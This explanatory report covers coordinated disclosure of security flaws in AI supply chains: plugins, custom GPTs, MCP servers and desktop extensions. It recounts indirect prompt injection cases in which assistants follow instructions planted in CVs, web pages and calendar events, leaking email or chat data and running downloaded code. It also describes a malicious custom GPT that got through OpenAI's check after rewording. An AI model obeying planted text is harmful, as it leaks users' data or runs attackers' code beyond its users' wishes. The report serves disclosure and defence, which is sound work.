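# Disclosure timelines for AI flaws that no single company can fix

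## What are the parts of an AI product, and who controls each?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can act on it, then publishing it after an agreed or announced time. It is simplest when one company wrote the faulty product and can repair it, but many AI products have no such company. A firm that gives its staff an AI assistant may rent the language model from one supplier, run it inside another supplier's software, connect it to company records through a third party's program, and choose the settings itself. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, 2025) calls these networks of outsourced models, data and tooling "AI supply chains" and argues that they lack the modularity and redundancy that would make a failure easy to find, isolate and correct.

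Besides the user and the researcher who finds the flaw, four parties matter in most cases. The *model provider* trains and serves the AI model. The *platform* is the product that combines models, plugins and data, such as a chat service, a coding tool or a business suite. The *deployer* is the organisation that configures an AI application and runs it for its staff or customers. The fourth party writes the program that links the assistant to outside tools and data. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs the ChatGPT platform.

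### One request, step by step

In an invented example, an employee of a furniture retailer asks an AI office assistant to summarise the latest complaint from a hotel and log a follow-up task. The platform sends the model a text containing the retailer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of available tools with a short description of each. The model responds with a call to a tool that looks up customer records. The platform passes the call to the program behind the tool, which fetches the complaint from the retailer's database and returns it. The platform adds the complaint to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The model then writes the summary and calls another tool to create the task. At this point the platform may ask the employee to approve.

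The exchange between platform and tool often follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. MCP has three roles. The *host* is the AI application itself, here the office platform. The host creates a *client*, a connector inside the application, for each outside program it connects to. Each outside program is a *server*, which offers tools and data and may run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet. The MCP documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. The host also keeps the full conversation, while a server should receive only the context it needs. Servers are easy to write, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a count of more than 21,000 reachable on the public internet by May 2026.

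| Party | Its part in the example | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model that reads the text and picks tools | Training, so that the model more often ignores instructions inside records | The tools that the retailer connects |
| Platform (MCP host) | The assembly of the text and the permission prompts | Which actions need approval, and how it marks outside text | The server's code |
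| MCP server's author | The lookup and task tools and their descriptions | Input checks, login requirements, the tools on offer | What the model does with a record once it has it |
| Deployer | The choice of tools, accounts and staff permissions | Disconnecting a tool, or giving it read-only access | The model, the platform's code and third-party server code |

In real products, control is less clearly divided. The platform shows permission prompts, but it has to know which actions need one. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires the developer of an MCP server to label every tool that creates, changes, deletes or sends something, so that ChatGPT can ask the user to confirm. If the developer mislabels a tool, the prompt may never appear. OpenAI checks the labels when a developer submits a plugin, and wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. But the developer can change the server after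 it is published. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, ChatGPT picks up these changes automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks.

### Plugins, custom GPTs and extensions

Companies sell and share these connections under several names. A *plugin* is, broadly, an add-on that gives an AI platform new abilities. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* currently uses the word for a bundle that can contain "skills" (written instructions for a kind of task), connections to services such as Slack, or both.

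A *custom GPT* is a version of ChatGPT configured for one purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists its parts as instructions, uploaded reference files, selected capabilities such as web search, and links to outside services. One kind of link, an "action", calls an external service that the GPT's builder specifies. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains that the builder marks whether an action is consequential. The user must approve a consequential action every time, but can choose to always allow other actions. In a company workspace, an administrator can also restrict actions to approved internet domains. OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins and has scheduled the standard retirement for 11 December 2026. Custom actions do not carry over automatically, so their owners must set up and test replacements.

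An *extension*, in the sense of Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions*, is a single installable file that contains an MCP server and everything the server needs to run. (OpenAI uses the same word for the interactive parts of a plugin.) The user double-clicks the file to install it in Claude Desktop, much as an add-on installs in a web browser. The server then runs on the user's own machine. Padilla points out that local servers of this kind run under the user's identity and inherit access to the user's files, so a flaw in one could be more serious than its simple packaging suggests.

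Platforms already divide some responsibilities among the parties in their own documents. OpenAI tells users that it does not audit or control how outside services use or store the data that a GPT sends them. It handles problems with installing the Coinbase plugin or linking an account, but refers everything about the account itself or a transaction to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI also gives some plugins a "Verified" badge after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness, but warns that the badge does not replace the customer's own security review. These rules concern customer support and data, and do not settle who must repair a security flaw, but they show where one company is likely to pass a report to another.

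Deployers control some settings, but a small firm that never changes them is running a configuration the vendor chose. OpenAI, for example, turns connected apps on by default in ChatGPT Business workspaces, while members of Enterprise workspaces cannot create plugins that use MCP servers until an administrator allows it.

### Indirect prompt injection

The flaw that most often falls outside any one party's control is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an AI system reads data containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and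 the model does so. The candidate had no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote a document that the system would later read.

Older software suffers from a similar confusion, but programmers know how to prevent it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries stop this by guaranteeing that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. Language models have no such guarantee, because a model receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's CV. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. In disclosure terms, there are *mitigations*, which make the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, but so far no *root-cause fix*, which would remove it.

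*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page is entitled to decide what the page contains, and a tool provider is entitled to return data, but neither is entitled to tell someone else's assistant what to do. The attack succeeds when the system fails to distinguish between the authority to supply content and the authority to give instructions.

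Suppose the hotel's complaint to the furniture retailer includes a sentence asking any AI that reads it to mark the case as top priority. The assistant summarises the complaint and also moves it to the head of the queue. Every component has done roughly what its maker intended. The server returned the correct record, the platform delivered it, and the model acted on a plausible instruction in the text. The retailer had connected a tool for changing priorities because its staff need one. Testing the server alone would reveal no fault, and testing the model alone would miss the effect on the queue because no queue would be connected. If the retailer disconnected the priority tool, the planted sentence could at most distort a summary. Preventing outsiders from writing into the records would keep the sentence from reaching the model.

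The underlying weakness belongs to the model, which cannot separate data from instructions whether or not a tool is connected. The harm arises only when an outsider's text is combined with a model that may obey it and a tool that can carry out its instructions.

The available mitigations are divided among the parties in the same way. A model provider can train the model to give the user's instructions precedence over anything in data that looks like an instruction. A platform can mark outside text as data before the model sees it. David C puts more weight on non-AI controls that limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides. He recommends, for example, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The retailer's assistant would then be unable to change priorities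 while reading a customer's complaint, because customers can't change them. The platform and deployer could together impose this rule without changing the model.

### Disclosure between one finder and one vendor

The standard procedure for reporting a flaw, set out in CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, assumes a simpler case with only two parties, a finder and a *vendor*, the maker of the product. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is a neutral body that helps finders and software vendors deal with one another.

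Suppose a researcher discovers that the retailer's record-lookup server returns other companies' records to anyone who words a request in a certain way. This is an ordinary programming error, and the server's author can correct it. Following CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the researcher reports the error privately to the author. The author checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work, and prepares a patch (a corrected version of the code), which the researcher may test. Then one or both of them publish an advisory, and deployers install the patch. The report normally comes with a *disclosure clock*, the period after which the researcher will publish, though people disagree about how long it should be and what should start it.

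The disclosure deadline is a response to a long dispute between vendors, who have considered it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, and finders, who have considered it irresponsible to leave a known flaw unpatched. CERT/CC avoids the older term "responsible disclosure" because each side uses it to describe its own preference.

Disclosure can be difficult even between two parties, because the finder may struggle to reach the vendor. This problem looks especially acute for small MCP servers. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one scan in July 2026, and about 72 hours later 41.6% of them had disappeared. This suggests that a server may be gone by the time anyone reads a private report about it. The figure does not measure neglect, since some owners may have been repairing or retiring a faulty server.

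Who installs the fix also varies. A vendor that runs its product as an online service, such as a hosted model or a remote MCP server, can fix it for every customer at once. But each copy of a desktop extension stays vulnerable until the new version reaches the computer it is installed on.

### Vertical and horizontal supply chains

For flaws that involve more than two parties, CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two patterns. In a *vertical* supply chain, many products share one faulty component. The component's maker (the *upstream* party) creates the fix, and the *downstream* makers whose products include the component each have to adopt it. Android phones have long been the standard example. The developer of a software library fixes it, Google adds the fix to Android, the phone manufacturer updates its own version of Android, and the network carrier tests the result before customers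 receive it. Each extra step makes the fix less likely to arrive in good time, or at all.

In a *horizontal* supply chain, many products contain the same weakness independently, and each maker has to write its own fix. This can happen when programmers copy the same bad example or when a shared specification is vague or wrong. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to protect their encrypted connections properly, and dealt with thousands of vendors. Flaws found in 2002 in products using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, remain among the most complex cases it has coordinated. CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare in ordinary software.

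Several kinds of AI flaw fit the vertical pattern well. If a popular MCP server package has a programming error, its author can correct it and everyone who bundled the package can update. A defect in a particular model also fits. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people reach Anthropic's Claude through its website, its programming interface and other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic would make any change to the model, but to find the fault it needs to know which version and route the reporter used, and most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

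Weaknesses in a shared protocol are horizontal, meaning they affect many companies at once. The MCP specification makes OAuth, a common login standard, optional, and 91.8% of the 414 servers that Padilla tested did not use it, though some may have used another form of login. Even if the specification became stricter, each operator would still have to update its own servers. Similarly, when an attack works on many companies' models, each provider must respond for its own model. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of such attacks do not share them by default, so the finder has to contact every provider separately.

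A deployer's own mistake, such as giving the assistant an account with far too much access, fits neither pattern. The deployer can correct it alone, so the two-party procedure is enough.

Indirect prompt injection through a combination of products also fits neither of CERT/CC's patterns, and it is a much harder case. Every assistant that reads outsiders' text shares the weakness, as in the horizontal pattern, but both patterns assume that somebody can produce a fix. Here the parties have only partial mitigations of different kinds. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* concedes that for AI systems it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. If a researcher reported the hotel's planted sentence to the server's author, the author could truthfully reply that the server had returned the right record.

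## What happened to reports about plugins, custom GPTs and extensions?

Some flaws in an AI product have an obvious owner, even when several companies built it. The best-documented examples come from the original ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 and shut down about a year later. Each plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside developer's website. Some also had permission to act in the user's accounts elsewhere, such as Google Drive or the code-hosting site GitHub.

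### Login flaws in the original plugins

*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes three kinds of flaw that Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, found in 2023. All three concerned how users connected plugins. ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's website, the user approved the connection, and the website passed a secret code back through the user's browser. ChatGPT then used the code, much like a password, to access the user's account with the plugin.

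One flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a code arrived, ChatGPT did not reliably check that the same user had started the installation. An attacker could send someone a genuine ChatGPT link containing the attacker's own code, and one click would install a plugin the attacker had chosen, which could then receive what the victim typed. Applications usually prevent this by issuing a random value at the start of the process and checking it at the end, but an attacker could guess the value ChatGPT issued. Only OpenAI could fix this flaw, and plugin developers did not have to change anything.

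Salt Labs also found a flaw in PluginLab, a service that developers used to build plugins. PluginLab issued login codes without checking who had requested them, so an attacker who knew a user's email address could take over that user's plugin account. Carmel demonstrated the attack on AskTheCode, a plugin that answers questions about a user's GitHub files, but the faulty code was in PluginLab and affected dozens of plugins. This is a vertical supply chain in CERT/CC's sense, and an easy one to fix, because PluginLab ran the login service and could repair it for all those plugins at once.

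The remaining flaw was in individual plugins, whose websites would send a login code to any address specified in the request, including an attacker's. Carmel's example is Charts by Kesem AI, but he found the same mistake in several other plugins, and each developer had to fix their own site. He also asked OpenAI to warn developers, since its documentation explained how to build the login step but barely covered security. A warning could have prevented new cases but would not have fixed existing ones.

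Salt Labs discovered the ChatGPT flaw on 25 June 2023 and sent OpenAI the details on 10 July. It reported the other two flaws to PluginLab and Kesem AI in September. After all three companies had fixed the flaws, Salt Labs sent them a draft of its article on 27 February 2024. It published the article on 13 March, eight months after its first report. PluginLab replied that it had investigated immediately and found no sign that anyone had compromised user data.

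In its press release, Salt Security (2024) described the fixes as quick and reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaws. Neither the article nor the press release dates the individual fixes, so their speed is hard to judge. The timeline also omits the unnamed plugins that shared Kesem AI's mistake. Users could no longer start conversations with any plugin from 19 March 2024, six days after Salt Labs published, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum.

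### Image leaks and OpenAI's replies

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had less success with OpenAI. His main finding was that when the model's answer contained the web address of an image, ChatGPT fetched the image automatically, whatever site it was on. Because a web address can carry extra text, an indirect prompt injection could make the model write an address containing part of the conversation, and whoever ran the site would receive that text. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found the same weakness a few days earlier.

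In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger says he first reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. He pointed out that plugins would let an attacker exploit it remotely by planting text on a page that a plugin would read. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that the image behaviour was a feature and that it planned no changes.

There was little doubt that OpenAI was responsible for this flaw, because it decided which images ChatGPT would load, even though a plugin might deliver the planted text. Rehberger had reported the same problem in Microsoft's Bing Chat. He recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft blocked the images in May 2023. The leak stayed open in ChatGPT because OpenAI did not accept that it was a flaw it should fix.

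Rehberger demonstrated a harder case with two plugins the same month. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page through WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites. Text on the page led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through a plugin from the automation company Zapier, then send a summary of it to an outside address through WebPilot. WebPilot had read the page it was supposed to read, and Zapier's plugin had responded to a request from the user's own ChatGPT session.

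According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Zapier responded promptly by requiring users to confirm such actions in an authenticated step. Without authentication, an attacker who controlled the conversation could have ChatGPT follow the confirmation link itself. The change protected Zapier's own users, but a web page could still trigger any other plugin that had no such step. Rehberger hoped OpenAI would offer a general solution, and he asked for a "security contract" setting out what each party had to guard against.

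OpenAI did introduce a rule barring plugins from its store if they acted without asking the user to confirm. Rehberger doubted that OpenAI was enforcing it. In *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, published on Embrace The Red, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably had access to users' accounts elsewhere. He tried a few of the 51 and found more that a web page could trigger. With one of them, Chat With Code, a malicious page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. He tested only a few plugins, which he chose himself, so we can't tell from his results how common the problem was, but some plugins had passed review without the required confirmation.

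By then Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times, with little or no response. He had also written to plugin developers, but some never answered, and some of their listed web addresses no longer worked. He concluded that he could not keep reporting the same weakness to one developer after another, and that OpenAI should deal with it once, in ChatGPT.

In September 2023 he combined the two problems. ChatGPT could use a plugin to save the whole conversation as a document, and the image leak would then reveal the document's address to the attacker. He records in Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* that he sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated reply. OpenAI had already classified his April report as "won't fix".

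### Custom GPTs and partial fixes

Custom GPTs, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, let an attacker write the instructions directly instead of planting text on a web page. For Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked the player for an email address and password, and sent the answers to his server through a hidden image. OpenAI's automatic check blocked the first version, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", but allowed it after he changed some of the wording. He then limited access to people with the link, to keep the GPT out of OpenAI's store.

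Rehberger reported the custom GPT on 13 November 2023. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two further messages. He published on 12 December, according to SecurityWeek.

OpenAI began to act within about nine days. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) noted on 21 December that ChatGPT now checked whether an image's address was safe before loading it. By then, more than eight months had passed since the April report. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity helped.

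The check reduced the leak but did not stop it. Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that it worked in the web version of ChatGPT but not in the iPhone app. He also tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine still loaded, enough to leak some text one character at a time. In October 2024 he reported several ways around the check. Some still worked in 2025, when he published Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He had asked OpenAI for an update several times in the month before and received none, and he left the exact attack text out of the post.

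OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and later explained the method in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. ChatGPT can freely open a web address that OpenAI's own crawler has already encountered, but treats one that the model has just composed as unsafe. Much as Rehberger had in 2023, the paper explains that a web address can carry private information as well as a destination. Rehberger considered the new check a significant improvement, but noted that an attacker could still spell out short messages using pages the crawler had already encountered, and that the check did not address prompt injection itself. In 2026 Check Point Research reported that conversations could also be leaked through the environment in which ChatGPT runs code, and showed that a malicious custom GPT could use this method too.

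### Who reviews third-party add-ons now

After the original plugins closed, OpenAI offered custom GPTs as their replacement and later added apps built on MCP. It opened app submissions to outside developers on 17 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The word "plugin" then returned with a new meaning. Timms (2026) recounts in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory on 9 July 2026. Some old plugins have successors in this system. For example, Zapier now directs former users of its plugin to an MCP server.

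OpenAI reviews third-party add-ons before listing them. When app submissions opened, VentureBeat reported that the company would check every new app against its guidelines. OpenAI now also requires developers to verify their identity, as individuals or businesses, before they submit a plugin. This may make it easier to reach owners like those Rehberger couldn't contact in 2023, although a verified developer may still not have a contact address that anyone monitors.

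OpenAI's approval alone does not give a plugin access to a company's data. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists four separate controls: whether the plugin is available, whether the workspace allows the app, what each employee's role permits, and what the outside account has authorised. A researcher who finds that a plugin can reach too much data may need to know which control allowed it before deciding whom to tell.

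Anthropic distributes desktop extensions for Claude through its own marketplace. Geordie, a security company, has warned that a marketplace listing can lead users to assume an extension has been vetted when it may not have been. Even careful vetting is limited if reviewers examine each add-on separately, because a reviewer can establish that a calendar extension returns the right events but cannot know what else each customer will install with it. Requiring confirmation, as OpenAI's 2023 rule did, partly addresses this problem, because a plugin that always needs the user's approval before acting is safer whatever triggered the request.

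### A calendar entry and Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which describes an attack that depends on a combination of extensions. A user has connected Claude Desktop to Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs on the user's computer. The user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event, titled "Task Management", contains instructions to download some code and run it. Claude reads the event through the calendar connection and carries out the instructions through Desktop Commander.

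LayerX did not disguise the instructions or word them in a special way. It called the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything, although they do have to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. The damage could be serious because the extensions run without a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. Someone who could add an event to the calendar could in effect run a program of their choice on the victim's computer.

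According to LayerX, the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. LayerX did not say how many of those users had both a calendar connection and an extension that runs code, so fewer may have been open to this particular attack. Geordie points out that Claude Desktop cannot run code in its default installation and that the user must have enabled both the connection and the extension.

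LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, this was LayerX's own score, which its researcher Roy Paz calculated using two versions of the scale.

LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing on 9 February, but has not said when it did so. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A threat model describes which attacks a developer thinks its product should withstand and which it leaves to someone else.

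Anthropic's fullest public explanation for leaving the flaw alone came from its spokesperson Jennifer Martinez, in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). She called the MCP feature in Claude Desktop a local development tool and said that users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. She said "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing protections. She added that the attack required a user who had deliberately installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". She acknowledged that prompt injection affects all language models and said Anthropic was working on it.

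The two companies' accounts differ on why users saw no confirmation prompt. LayerX wrote that none appeared, and Paz told CSO Online that Claude does not consult the user before passing data from one extension to another. Martinez attributed the missing prompts to a choice the user had made earlier. Both could be right if LayerX tested with approvals switched off, but its report does not describe the permission settings it used. Those settings affect how far the user's configuration was to blame, but not whether the makers of the extensions could have solved the problem.

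The calendar extension's developer had little to repair. The extension returned the event accurately, and calendars routinely contain text from other people, including to-do lists. The developer could remove text that resembles a command, but this would damage ordinary entries and miss any instruction phrased in an unexpected way. The developer also doesn't control whether the user has installed something that can run code.

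Desktop Commander's author had a different problem, because the extension is meant to run commands it receives from Claude. It does not have access to the whole conversation, so it could not easily distinguish a command the user wanted from one that began in a calendar event. The author could make the extension ask the user to approve each command, as Zapier had done in 2023. That would make the attack harder, but it would also interrupt legitimate work and protect only that extension's users. Claude could still pass a calendar event's instructions to another extension able to run code.

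Claude decides which extensions to combine, and Anthropic controls the application where this happens. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that the application lacked a confirmation step between the harmless data source and the tool that runs code. He added that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding tool, Claude Code. Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI company Oakie.ai, thought that Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. But he thought nobody could "fix" an agent's ability to chain actions, because that is what agents are for. He wanted the companies using Claude to control which extensions their staff install.

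Even Paz, one of the critics, estimated that a fix would take weeks and require a full redesign. According to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, LayerX said Anthropic also refused because a fix would limit Claude's freedom to combine tools and so make it less useful.

### Which reports could be divided

| Flaw | Reported | Who could correct it | Response | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
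| Plugin installation in ChatGPT | 10 July 2023 | OpenAI | Fixed by 27 February 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| PluginLab's login codes | September 2023 | PluginLab | Fixed by 27 February 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| Kesem AI's login page | September 2023 | Kesem AI | Fixed by 27 February 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| Image leak in ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | OpenAI | Refused at first; partial fixes from December 2023 | 2023 |
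| WebPilot and Zapier together | Date not given | Neither plugin's author alone | Zapier added a confirmation step | May 2023 |
| Calendar and Desktop Commander together | Date not given | Neither extension's author alone | Anthropic declined | 9 February 2026 |

Salt Labs could divide its findings because each flaw was independent of the others. Carmel notes, for example, that an attacker could have exploited PluginLab's mistake by contacting a plugin directly, without using ChatGPT. PluginLab could therefore confirm and fix the flaw without waiting for OpenAI, and Salt Labs could hold its article until all three companies had finished.

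Rehberger's image leak was just as easy to assign to a company, yet it stayed open for months. Finding the right company helps only if it agrees there is something to fix. Still, the discussion concerned one function in one product, and Microsoft's fix in Bing Chat was evidence that a company could change it.

LayerX could not divide its report in a similar way. Removing either the calendar connection or Desktop Commander would stop the attack on a particular computer, but neither contained a separate error that its author could correct. LayerX could have asked the makers of extensions that run code to add confirmation steps, but this would have produced many partial fixes and left the underlying behaviour unchanged. After Anthropic declined, LayerX advised users not to run MCP connectors on any system where security matters.

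## What happened when the flaw lay in a shared tool protocol?

The calendar attack needed two extensions that each worked as intended. A dispute that became public two months later concerned code in one place, the official software kits that developers use to build MCP applications. Anthropic considered the code correct, and the security company that complained about it ended up making more than 30 separate reports, even though this looked like a vertical supply chain, in which one upstream change could protect everyone downstream.

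### How a setting becomes a command

A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code that developers build into their own products. The MCP project publishes official SDKs for ten programming languages, including Python, TypeScript and Java. An SDK can start an MCP server on the same computer as the AI application. The two programs then exchange text over "standard input and output" (*stdio*), a basic channel between programs.

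The kit starts the server using a command and any arguments set in the application's configuration. In an example from LangChain, a framework for building AI applications, the command runs Python on a file that contains a small maths server. Cantina, a security company, traced how the Python and TypeScript kits handle these settings and found that both use the command to launch a program on the user's machine, which inherits the application's privileges.

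The kit runs the command without first checking that it will start an MCP server, then tries to connect to the program over MCP. If the program isn't an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but by then the program has already run.

This is dangerous only when someone other than the user can influence the configuration, because the user could have run the same program anyway. Suppose the furniture retailer hosts a tool for building AI assistants, with a web page for adding MCP servers. Anyone who can use that page can enter a command, and the retailer's computer will run it. An attacker could then read whatever the tool can reach, such as customer records or passwords for other services.

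OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways outsiders could do this. Some products let visitors enter a command directly, in several cases without logging in. Upsonic and Flowise accepted only certain programs, but OX bypassed the restriction by using those programs' own options. Other products left stdio off their settings page but still accepted requests to use it. An indirect prompt injection could also make a coding assistant add a server to its own configuration. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, did this without any action by the user. The other assistants OX found to be affected required the user's approval for the change, though the user might not understand what it did.

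### From one research tool to Anthropic

OX's work ran from November 2025 to April 2026. The company found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that let users specify their own local MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, which GPT Researcher used to connect to the server. They then traced the behaviour to the original MCP code.

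OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's longer account. Anthropic and LangChain both replied that the behaviour was expected. Anthropic then changed its security policy, but the kits still launched commands as before. Accounts differ on whether the policy change took seven or nine days. The new text advised developers to use MCP adapters "with caution", especially stdio ones, and made developers responsible for securing their own code.

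OX Security says in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that it repeatedly recommended changes to the protocol and that Anthropic declined them. OX then told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic raised no objection. Since Anthropic did not plan a fix, it had little reason to ask for more time. But many makers of the affected products still had repairs to make, and Anthropic's lack of objection could not settle the publication date for them.

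### More than 30 reports downstream

When OX published in April 2026, it listed ten products. A *CVE number* is a flaw's entry number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Product | CVE number | Status at publication | Detail in OX's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported | Latest version affected |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched | Stable fix in version 1.83.7 |
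| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported | All versions affected |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported | Version 4.3.1 affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched | No fixed version named |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported | Version 0.3.1 affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported | Jaaz's own hosted service not affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning | Warning added from version 0.72.0 |
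| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported | All versions affected |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched | Fixed on the official website; latest download affected |

OX marked three products as patched, six as reported and one as carrying a warning. Its table is headed as a list of ten CVE numbers but contains only nine different ones, because Jaaz and Bisheng are both listed as CVE-2026-33224. This appears to be a copying error, since OX's advisory gives Jaaz the number CVE-2026-30616, and *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, confirms that number. INCIBE's entry rates the Jaaz flaw as high, at 7.3 out of 10, while OX called it critical.

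The status labels are imprecise. "Reported" could describe a maintainer who was working on a fix, one who had refused, or one who had never replied. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, told Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that Windsurf's security team had not responded and that the flaw remained open. "Patched" is also imprecise, since DocsGPT had fixed its own website while the version that other organisations download and run was still vulnerable. Upsonic had left the feature in place and told users about the risk.

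The three-out-of-ten figure covers only the products in the table, so it isn't a repair rate for all of OX's reports. The advisory also covers products missing from the table, including LangFlow, which had no CVE number, and Letta, which had fixed its official website. Flowise and LangBot appear in the advisory with their own CVE numbers. OX withheld the names of three more products, which gave their makers some protection after the general method became public.

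Many recipients refused. OX names 13 projects and products whose makers considered the behaviour expected, including LangChain's adapter, Amazon and NVIDIA projects, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's own Claude Code. Some makers replied that their product was supposed to let users run code. Others, who maintained only the connecting layer, said that developers using it had to secure their own applications. A third group ran the commands inside a sandbox. OX accepted that a sandbox would protect other users' data from an attacker, but pointed out that the attacker could still use the computing power for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

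Other researchers had already found the same weakness but had not treated it as one problem. OX's advisory lists five earlier CVEs, for products including LibreChat and Cursor, from separate reports of untrusted input reaching stdio settings. Each report could lead to a fix in one product without prompting anyone to check the others.

OX's best-known figures measure possible exposure. It cited more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download total seems to add 73 million for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which flyingpenguin lists separately. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python kit, so a single installation may count twice. An application that uses the kit is also safe from this attack if no outsider can influence its stdio settings. OX's stronger evidence is that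 it ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic has said little in public. When OX published its findings, VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* noted that the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on record was "expected". Anthropic's fuller explanations come from its replies to OX, which OX passed on.

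In the reply ITPro printed, Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for a coding assistant that asks before editing its own configuration, but it does not fit a web application where an outsider enters the command and the owner never sees a permission request. In a second, broader reply, quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic described launching a program as an explicit part of how stdio servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

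The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains this position. A local server is a program the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already run code on the user's computer, whatever the kit does. The policy warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves it to whoever deploys the server to isolate it by reducing its privileges. The maintainers were blunter in meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

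The project does set requirements for applications. According to Cantina, an application that offers one-click setup of a local server must first show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. On this view, an application that adds a server without asking, as Windsurf did, is at fault, and the kit only carried out the application's request.

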